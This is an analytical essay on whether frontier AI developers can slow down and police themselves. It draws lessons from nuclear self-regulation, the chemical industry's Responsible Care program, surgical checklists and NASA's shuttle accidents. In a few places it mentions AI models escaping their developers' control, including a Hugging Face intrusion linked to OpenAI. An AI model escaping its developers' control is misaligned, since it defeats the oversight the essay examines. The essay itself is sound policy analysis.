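Both versions of the game assume that each company would prefer that they all wait rather than race. Karnofsky doubts this, so he rejects the idea that the race is a coordination problem. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said that too many of the people involved don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He thought progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the field.

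Suppose Karnofsky is right about one company, and a joint wait is worth only 1 to it instead of 4. In the first game, that company proceeds whatever it believes about its rival, and proof that the rival is waiting only confirms that it would be proceeding alone. A penalty of 3 wouldn't stop it either, because it would still get 2 by proceeding alone and only 1 by waiting. The penalty would have to exceed 4. Karnofsky's view therefore weakens the case for voluntary agreements but strengthens the case for law. He himself said that a really low level of risk would require everyone to follow the same rules.

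The events of 2026 count somewhat against Karnofsky's view. Several rivals' leaders said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and their senior researchers signed the letter, though it is easy to support a slowdown that depends on everyone else. OpenAI's pauses are better evidence because they delayed real work, although they followed security failures. But Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest gains the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit the pace of development. Karnofsky also has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, one of its founders, which is a reason for caution about his argument that the company would do little good by dropping out. The industry probably includes some companies that would slow down if others did and some that prefer to race, and one that prefers to race could be enough to break up an agreement among the others.

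### Staff, investors and the White House

Employees have some influence because good researchers are hard to replace. The September statements came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about AI, and Amodei took the title of his essay from the employees' letter. How much this pressure moved him is unclear, since he had signed the letter himself and gave other reasons for the essay. The employees also didn't threaten to quit in the letter. Many AI employees own shares in their companies, so they have some of the same interests as investors.

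Investors were pushing mostly the other way. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares, with talk of a $30 trillion market. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) added that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 (photo caption in BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026), eleven days before Amodei announced the training delay. OpenAI said it would hold off on its own share sale this year while it continued its safety work. That spares it one source of pressure for now, though its existing investors still expect a return.

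The White House opposed a slowdown because it didn't want to lose the American lead over China. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei notes that the accord encourages steps similar to embedded evaluation, so it may help with verification, but it adds no penalty for companies that don't slow down. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to make AI regulation a priority, but a law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

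So far, the pressure to slow down has produced public support from executives and some short delays. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, while Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much competition discourages the company from waiting longer, although he calls the shorter wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### Would the rules protect the public or the leaders?

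Critics accuse Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, in which rules protect established companies instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Its main example is the proposal to let the federal government block models that fail safety tests, which it says would restrict open-source AI.

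Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. According to Fortune (2026), he said that the effect of regulation depends on the rule, so it is too simple to see all regulation as a route to capture, as some people in Silicon Valley do, or as a check on corporate power, as others do. He added that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies.

His proposals differ in this respect. A waiting period mostly burdens whoever has the strongest model, which in November was arguably Anthropic. The critics' charge fits compulsory testing better. If testing costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.05% of revenue from a developer with $10 billion but 10% from one with $50 million. Exempting small companies, as California does from its heavier duties, would solve much of this problem. It would not help a large developer of open-weight models, which can't rely on filters running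 on its own servers to pass a safety test. Blocking such a model may be justified, but Anthropic would still benefit.

Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as attempts at regulatory capture. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that complying with a federal law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite on both.

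Karpf objects that the proposals may be too weak to restrain the leading companies. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This criticism applies more strongly to Hassabis's standards body, at least in its voluntary phase, because the companies it reviewed would also fund it.

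## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

An industry-funded standards body like the one Hassabis proposed would have precedents in nuclear power and chemicals, where companies have tried to police each other. American nuclear utilities founded such a body after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Chemical companies wrote a joint code of conduct, Responsible Care, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Companies in both industries had learned that the public would blame all of them for one company's disaster. But the nuclear body inspected and ranked its members, while for about fifteen years the chemical industry's trade association let its members grade themselves.

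### Why utilities inspect each other's reactors

A second accident could have ended nuclear power in the United States, because electricity can also come from coal or gas. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that each company with a reactor license was "a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the industry acted on this idea.

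Some invented numbers show how strong the incentive was. Suppose a utility owns one of 100 reactors, and each has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of an accident at one of the other 99 is

$$1 - 0.999^{99} \approx 9.4\%.$$

Almost all the danger to the utility's nuclear business therefore comes from reactors it doesn't control. This gives it good reason to pay for inspections of other companies' plants and to accept inspections of its own.

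Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Its inspectors assess a plant's staff, equipment, procedures and management. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) reports that they made more than 1,200 visits in the three decades from 1980, or over 16 per plant. INPO briefs the company's chief executive in person, with the company's managers in the room. It also grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5, and once a year it shows all the chief executives each other's grades. One of them told Rees that the people with top grades "puff up" while those with fours and fives sit feeling uneasy. He called this "management by embarrassment".

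INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, which led its inspectors to word them so tactfully that they were of little use. It then restricted each report to the plant's owner, and INPO's head says discussions became more candid. METR has published blunt criticism of Anthropic, so publicity doesn't always soften a review, but AI companies don't run METR, whereas INPO's board consists of chief executives from the industry. INPO's founders first wanted outside directors but decided that utilities wouldn't accept outsiders' authority.

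INPO's grades also mattered to insurers and regulators, who could do more than embarrass a company. At least one utility had to let INPO send every inspection report to the utility's insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, as a condition of coverage. An insurer can respond to a bad report by raising premiums or ending coverage. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor, which INPO has no power to do.

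### Four years of warnings at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, was a hard test of this system. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a history of the case for the company's board in January 1988, and the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

After an inspection in December 1984, INPO told the chief executive that performance was declining and that managers were unwilling to confront poor work. A year later it gave the plant a 5. Pate met privately with the company's top two executives, and senior NRC officials complained too. In late 1986 the grade improved to 4. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift.

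The NRC learned this from six General Electric engineers. The company had assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional, but the operators resented them. Pate thought this resentment probably made the operators' behavior worse, much as Schein would expect of a new driving force. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw, without success, and then went to the NRC. Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

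Even after the shutdown, the company insisted the trouble was confined to the plant. INPO gave Peach Bottom another 5 that fall. At the meeting about an INPO visit in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why the team was telling him about these problems when the company had just reorganized. Pate took the matter to the board. He called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to send his letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on February 3, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). New managers carried out INPO's reforms, and the plant's safety and reliability improved.

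Taylor and Wolak use the episode to show that INPO can enforce its recommendations, but their account leaves out the NRC's shutdown order. By the time of that order, INPO had spent more than two years on warnings, bad grades and private meetings without fixing the plant. INPO was more useful afterward, when it could show the board that the same problems had recurred in 1984, 1985, 1986 and 1987. That record was evidence that senior management was at fault, and it made it hard to go on blaming a few sleepy operators.

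An AI assessor that can speak only to approved employees, as is generally the case for Apollo at OpenAI, could easily miss the kind of information those engineers had.

### What the plant records can prove

American reactors produced less than half of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. Unplanned outages became rarer, and fell faster after Three Mile Island. The plants with the highest risk of an outage improved most, as one would expect if the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was pressing the weakest plants to improve, although the worst performers in any group also tend to improve by chance. INPO's own index, which combines output with safety measures such as emergency shutdowns, almost doubled between 1995 and 2004.

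INPO's contribution to this is hard to measure because nearly all the utilities joined at once, leaving no group of similar American plants for comparison. The NRC also changed its oversight after the accident, companies merged, and some state regulators began to reward plants for running more of the time. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's own NEI, credits company culture, the NRC and INPO, among other factors.

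INPO may also have weakened the regulator it depended on. The watchdog group POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". A regulator that relies on an industry's inspectors can save money for years, but it may lose the expertise to notice when they are too lenient.

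### A chemical code without penalties

The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that such codes emerged only in industries that the public and government distrusted. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning.

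The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no results for them to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without a target, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each chief executive signed an annual self-assessment. One of the association's board members described its approach as gentle, with no force behind it.

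*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this gentle approach worked. The study used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals, and covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated the pollution expected from a facility of a given size and type, and scored each company by how far its facilities departed from that estimate.

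Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the program. Members' scores also improved by 0.045 less per year than non-members'. That gap is statistically significant but small, since the yearly change in a company's score typically varied by about 0.4. In a second comparison, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the program began, while members' rose by only about two.

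King and Lenox suggest that the program may have focused public attention on the companies outside it. Members could use it as a "smoke screen", adopting the code on paper while continuing to pollute, which would be a case of decoupling. But the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members did improve, though slowly.

### The trouble with comparing members and non-members

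Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members before the program had any effect. This is the selection problem:

$$\text{observed gap} = \text{effect of the program} + \text{gap without the program}.$$

Suppose non-members cut their pollution by 5% a year. Members have older factories and would have managed only 2% without the program, but it helps them reach 3%. A simple comparison would suggest that the program slowed members' cuts by two percentage points a year, when it sped them up by one. The comparison can also overstate the program's benefit if companies that were about to clean up anyway join for the publicity.

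One remedy is to compare each company with itself before and after joining. When King and Lenox did this, members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this comparison.

Another remedy, used by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, is to look for influences on a company's decision to join that don't directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program. If the Louisiana plant then becomes cleaner, the pressure in New Jersey can't be the direct cause, so the program probably is. This reasoning fails if Dow develops a cleaner process in New Jersey and also uses it in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran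 and Finger ran statistical checks for this, but these can't rule it out completely.

An early draft, covering 2,735 plants, found no reduction in pollution per employee. The final version, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership in the program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. The size of the estimate evidently depends on the data and method, but neither version found evidence that the program reduced pollution on average.

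Yet the same program seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants, or about 15% assuming the same starting rate as in the first estimate. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

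Self-interest may explain why accidents fell and pollution didn't. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that accidents in the American chemical industry cause losses of $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A company whose plant explodes bears much of the loss itself, while its neighbors bear most of the harm from its legal pollution. Companies therefore welcome advice from each other on preventing explosions, even without a penalty for ignoring it.

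### Outside certification

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the chemical industry answered its critics in 2002 by saying it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a security program with outside verification. The industry's trade association also announced that every member would need independent auditors to certify its management system. It launched the certification scheme in 2005 and gave members until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

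*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. It compared emissions at members' plants, before and after certification began, with emissions at other chemical plants, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, though accidents are rare enough that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

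An earlier draft of the emissions study, by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), suggests two reasons. The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, not whether it met a particular limit on emissions. And by 2002, laws already covered 75% of the program's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, so certification could add less. These results are a warning to AI developers who plan to have auditors confirm that they follow their own frameworks, because an auditor can truthfully certify that a company follows a weak framework.

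King and Lenox had proposed going further than certification by giving "informed outsiders" the power to impose penalties. Responsible Care brought in outsiders, but the main penalty was still the threat of expulsion, and the association had expelled no members for non-compliance in the program's first decade.

### When competition makes plants safer

About half of American nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power in competitive markets, mostly around 2000. This change provides a rare test of whether competition weakens safety. Critics expected the new owners to cut corners on safety.

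In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that utilities sold with changes at reactors they kept, which removes the effect of nationwide trends. Unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all declined at the sold reactors, though the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Electricity production at these reactors rose at the same time, so the declines didn't come from running them less.

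Hausman thinks the reason is that an unsafe plant loses money when it has to shut down. Taylor and Wolak give typical market prices of $50 to $60 per megawatt-hour and a running cost of about $15. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day above its running costs, which it loses during a shutdown. Under price regulation, a utility had less to lose because it could recover its approved costs from customers.

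The same incentive can also work against safety. Prices in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when such a reactor would have earned almost $3 million in an hour. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might keep a reactor running through such a price peak despite doubts about its safety.

*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) found problems in the data and methods of this research. Correcting them made the effect on emergency shutdowns much smaller, and it was no longer significant when 2008 and 2009 were also excluded. The evidence that competition improved safety is therefore weak, but there is no sign that competition made safety measurably worse. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a rare catastrophe. Hausman also stresses that her explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants.

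That dependence limits what the result implies for AI. A reactor owner gains nothing by finishing an inspection before a rival does, whereas an AI developer can win customers by releasing a model first. Unsafe conduct also rarely stops an AI company's income. OpenAI's eleven-day halt in September was costly but self-imposed. If a regulator could order such halts, competition might give developers a reason to prevent the incidents that lead to them.

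### Which conditions AI developers share

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Very strong | Strong | Partial |
| Number of companies | 45 plant operators in 1995, about 25 by 2012 | About 1,500, most outside the program | About a dozen with safety frameworks in early 2026 |
| Measurable failures | Shutdowns, fires, radiation exposure | Emissions and accidents | Some security incidents; few agreed measures of dangerous capability |
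| Insurers | Received some INPO reports | No visible role in the program | No visible role so far |
| Regulator | Can close a plant | Enforces pollution laws | Mostly enforces disclosure |

The AI industry resembles the nuclear industry most in its small number of companies. A dozen chief executives can meet in one room, and they probably care about each other's opinions as much as utility executives did. But developers of open-weight models in other countries may never join a self-regulatory body, and an accident with one of their models could still hurt the rest of the industry.

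Shared reputation puts less pressure on AI developers than it did on nuclear operators, because customers who distrust one developer can move to another. Still, the Hugging Face intrusion led to calls for industry-wide rules. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have little incentive to police each other because the economy can't do without banking. If companies and armies come to depend on AI in the same way, developers will have less reason to fear that a rival's accident could shut them all down.

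Measurement is a bigger obstacle. INPO could compare emergency shutdowns at dozens of reactors over decades. A similar body for AI could compare how fast developers stop escaped models, but not how likely those models are to cause a catastrophe. A ranking based only on what is easy to count could have the same weakness as the chemical industry's certificates.

Secrecy is also an obstacle. Most utilities in INPO's early years did not compete for customers, so they lost little by showing each other their faults. By contrast, Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence because it might help competitors. Competition doesn't make a body like INPO impossible, since INPO survived the sale of half the reactors into competitive markets, but it had twenty years to build trust before then.

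AI developers mainly lack what Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a regulator that can act on an industry body's findings. King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often prevents competitors from punishing each other. The nuclear industry's own standards body, INPO, didn't need to punish anyone because it could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it had done so twice by the time King and Lenox wrote. An AI standards body could send a similar warning to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 gives that office no power to stop a model.

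## Whether safety reforms last: surgical checklists and NASA

Peach Bottom's grade improved a few months before regulators learned that its operators were sleeping on shift, so a better grade didn't mean the plant had changed. Surgery and spaceflight have longer records of what happens after an organization adopts a safety practice. Hospitals around the world adopted a short surgical checklist within a few years, but many never completed all of it. NASA reorganized its safety work after losing the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, then lost Columbia in 2003, partly because of similar weaknesses.

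### Eight hospitals and a checklist

The World Health Organization (WHO) checklist has 19 items, which a surgical team goes through aloud at three points. At "Sign In", before anesthesia, staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies. At "Time Out", before the first cut, team members introduce themselves and the surgeon describes what could go wrong. At "Sign Out", before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needles or sponges are missing and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

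Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing it and 3,955 patients afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

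The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the checklist. This is a real concern because complications at one hospital fell from 11.6% to 7%, even though staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist arrived. The new introductions and briefings may have helped, though the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have been more careful because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but staff could have known about the study without seeing an observer. The researchers also left open how long the improvement would last.

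### Ontario's mandate and South Carolina's program

Health authorities acted before the answer was known. Britain's National Health Service launched a nationwide checklist program within weeks, and Ontario required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications hardly changed, and neither difference was statistically significant.

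South Carolina tried a slower, voluntary approach. According to Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*, hospitals followed a twelve-step program in which they adapted the checklist, tried it on a small scale, and then watched and coached their teams. Almost every hospital took part in at least one activity, but only 14 had completed the program by December 2013. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) compared those 14 with 44 others in the state.

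| | Eight-hospital trial | Ontario | South Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for adoption | Research project | Public reporting requirement | Voluntary program with coaching |
| Comparison | Before and after | Before and after | Change at completing hospitals against change at others |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% | 3.38% (others 3.50%) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% | 2.84% (others 3.71%) |

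The death rates in different columns aren't comparable, because most of Ontario's operations were day surgery and the South Carolina figures cover only patients who stayed in the hospital. What matters is the change. In South Carolina, the death rate at the completing hospitals, relative to the others, was multiplied by

$$\frac{2.84/3.38}{3.71/3.50} \approx 0.79.$$

That is a fall of about 21%, or 22% after statistical adjustment.

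### Four explanations for the gap

Defenders of the checklist blame the way Ontario's hospitals used it. The hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody audited the figures. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted them in an editorial quoted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Bryce Taylor, a former surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, writes with three colleagues in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that some surgeons there needed repeated reminders to take it seriously. If staff completed the form without having the conversation it calls for, that would be decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense.

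A rough calculation shows that skipped steps could account for the gap. At one Dutch hospital, teams fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39% of operations. Suppose Ontario's teams did the same, and that a completed checklist cuts deaths by a third, as in the richer hospitals of the first trial, while an incomplete one does nothing. Deaths would then fall by about 13%, which is well within the margin of error of the roughly 8% fall that the study found. This doesn't prove that Ontario's teams were skipping steps.

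The hospitals may also have adopted the checklist too quickly. More than a third started in the same month, April 2010. The province required no team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals said they had used some kind of educational program or special effort to introduce the checklist.

Urbach's team mainly measured results in the fourth to sixth months after adoption, which others think was too early, but it found similar results over shorter and longer periods. Scotland provides better evidence that checklists take time to work. Its safety program supported and monitored hospitals for several years, and surgical deaths fell by 39%, with no such change among patients who didn't have surgery.

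The remaining explanation is that the first trial overstated the checklist's benefit. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach's team points out that halving deaths is more than all the checklist's steps could achieve together, and probably more than perfect medical care could. They add that surgical teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, so a study that counts only patients whose checklists were completed leaves out many of those most likely to die. This second objection is strong against some later studies but weak against the first trial, which enrolled patients whether or not their teams completed the checklist.

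The South Carolina result has its own selection problem, because hospitals that finish a twelve-step program are probably good at improving things generally. Urbach and Justin Dimick made this point in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate with Haynes and Atul Gawande, who led the checklist's development. They also noted that there was no effect on deaths across the state as a whole. Haynes and Gawande largely conceded that studies like theirs may pick out "improvers", but replied that even motivated teams need a tool. Death rates at the two groups of hospitals had moved in parallel before the program, so the hospitals that finished it weren't already reducing deaths faster. But they could still have improved for other reasons, such as a new chief executive who arrived in 2011 and made other changes.

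Checklists may still have a modest benefit. Ontario's results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out a halving. The only randomized trial published by 2019, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. Training doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American program with team training and coaching. Infections after bowel surgery fell by half in that program, but deaths stayed level.

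### The part that teams stopped doing

Auckland City Hospital took part in the first trial. About two years later, a medical student watched 100 operations there for *Compliance and quality in administration of a surgical safety checklist* (Vogts, Hannam and colleagues, 2011). Teams did the Sign In 99 times, the Time Out 94 times and the Sign Out twice. When they did these first two stages, they covered on average 56% of the items at Sign In and 69% at Time Out.

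The Sign Out probably failed because no clear event prompts it. Anesthesia and the first cut are definite events that the whole team is waiting for. The end of an operation is vaguer, and the nurses who run the checklist are busy counting instruments. Nurses also tended to drop the questions they put to anesthetists, perhaps because the answers were often curt or never came. These are small restraints in Lewin's sense, and a manager would have trouble seeing them in the hospital's reports.

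Taking part in a trial may still have a lasting effect. *A prospective, observational study of the effects of implementation strategy on compliance* (Hannam, Glass and colleagues, 2013) compared a hospital from the original trial with a neighbor that had adopted the checklist on its own. Teams at the trial hospital did the Time Out in 99% of operations, against 48% at the neighbor. But when the neighbor's teams used the checklist, more of them paid attention, and surgeons and anesthetists there shared the job of leading it with nurses. A hospital can therefore use the checklist in nearly every operation while few of its staff pay attention to it.

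Patient Safety Learning's *Scaling safety* (2018) reports that chief executives and physicians were more involved at the South Carolina hospitals that did best than at comparison hospitals, and that staff attended more in-person meetings and teamwork training. Even with this support, teams completed at least 80% of the checklist items in only about half of the operations watched by the program's own observers, according to *Factors Associated with Effective Implementation of a Surgical Safety Checklist* (Singer, Berry and colleagues, 2024).

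### NASA between Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on the cold morning of January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. A rubber seal called an O-ring had failed in one of its booster rockets. A presidential commission led by William Rogers blamed both the seal and the way NASA had decided to launch. NASA didn't fly another shuttle for 32 months.

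The shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning to Earth. Foam from its fuel tank had damaged the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered the wing during reentry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

| Problem | Reform after Challenger | What the board found in 2003 |
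|---|---|---|
| Schedule pressure | Fewer flights, and no more commercial satellites | A fixed date of February 19, 2004 for a stage of the space station, with a countdown on managers' screens |
| Weak safety staff | A headquarters safety office reporting to NASA's administrator | Safety staff still depended for money on the programs they checked |
| Scattered authority | Headquarters took control of the shuttle program | NASA had returned control to its Houston center in 1996 |
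| Known faults | A redesigned booster joint | Foam loss treated as a maintenance matter |

The redesigned joint held on all 110 flights after Challenger. It lasted because nobody had to remember to use it and no busy manager could skip it. The organizational reforms did not become permanent, or "refreeze" in Lewin's terms. They needed money and attention every year, and the shuttle program's purchasing power fell by about 40% in the decade before Columbia.

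The schedule affected safety decisions without any manager having to choose to take a risk. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank struck one of Atlantis's boosters. Managers could have classified this as an anomaly that NASA had to resolve before flying again, but that might have delayed the space station. They gave it a lower classification, and flights continued. After Columbia's launch, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers didn't pursue the requests. The board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual rule was to prove that it was safe.

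### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan argued that NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had mostly followed the rules, and had come to accept a danger through a repeated sequence of reasonable-looking decisions. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The sequence runs like this:

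1. Engineers see a sign of danger. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, they found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, which the design didn't allow for.
2. They officially acknowledge that the risk is higher than they thought.
3. They review the evidence. Tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it.
4. They officially accept the risk, which now has a technical justification.
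5. The shuttle flies and returns safely, and this becomes part of the evidence at the next review.

When worse erosion appears, engineers compare it with what they accepted last time rather than with the original design. Suppose each review accepts 20% more damage than the one before. Each increase looks small, but after five reviews the limit is about two and a half times what it was ($1.2^5 \approx 2.5$).

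The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. They had little data on cold launches, and O-rings had also been damaged on a warm day, so their case looked weak by the standards of earlier reviews. NASA's managers challenged it, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

Safe flights were also poorer evidence than they seemed. If every launch had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row, which is what NASA had before Challenger, would be

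$$0.99^{24} \approx 79\%.$$

If each flight had a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of 87 safe flights between the two accidents would be 42%. NASA could not tell from that run of successes, or from the one before the first accident, whether its shuttle was safe enough.

Vaughan seems to put too little blame on the schedule and on managers' authority over their engineers. The danger never became normal to everyone. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in a memo six months before the accident that a failed joint could kill the crew. In 1985 managers also formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, then waived the restriction for one flight after another. The rules permitted waivers, but the restriction had little effect because managers waived it every time.

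A bigger problem is that the theory explains how a dangerous deviation comes to be accepted but doesn't help anyone identify it beforehand. By the time of the Columbia accident, 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle components in the most critical category were flying under waivers, and almost none of these accepted deviations ever caused a disaster. Any complicated machine has a similar list. The Columbia report also doesn't independently confirm the theory, because Vaughan worked for the board and helped write its chapter comparing the two accidents.

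The theory is also easy to overuse. It only loosely fits the warnings that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion, because there was no long series of reviews in which the company slowly got used to escapes.

The board therefore proposed an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost and the sole power to grant waivers. The safety office created after Challenger reported to the right person, but this authority would also have controlled the waivers that the shuttle program needed to fly.

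### Safety projects in 29 Dutch companies

*Evaluating Safety Management and Culture Interventions to Improve Safety* (Andrew Hale and colleagues, 2010) covers more ordinary workplaces than hospitals and NASA. The Dutch government had subsidized 17 projects to reduce accidents in 29 companies. Hale's team evaluated the projects, then looked for what distinguished those that had worked from those that hadn't.

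The main difference was the energy and creativity of top managers and, above all, of the project's coordinator, who was typically the company's safety professional. Projects also seemed to do better when their measures got workers and their managers talking constructively, gave line managers a reason to care, and improved how the company monitored its safety and learned from the results.

This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies had applied for money to improve, nobody assigned the measures at random, and most projects tried several at once. A coordinator may also look energetic because the project is going well. But the finding agrees with South Carolina's, where success was associated with the involvement of chief executives and physicians, and with the role Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer played in getting the weapons filters built. It also suggests that a good practice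 can fail if its coordinator leaves.

### What an AI developer could and couldn't copy

The Auckland observations suggest that a developer should make each check a condition for some later step, as OpenAI does with its "blocking" evaluation. Checks are most likely to lapse when, like the Sign Out, they come after everyone has got what they wanted. An example would be a review of how a model behaved in its first three months on sale, since by then the staff are busy with the next model.

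The checklist cases also suggest watching what people do instead of asking them. In Auckland, a medical student who recorded observations on a form learned more in two months about how the checklist was used than Ontario's ministry could learn from years of reported compliance percentages. An outside assessor at an AI company could similarly sit in on a few release decisions and note who raised concerns and whether anybody answered them.

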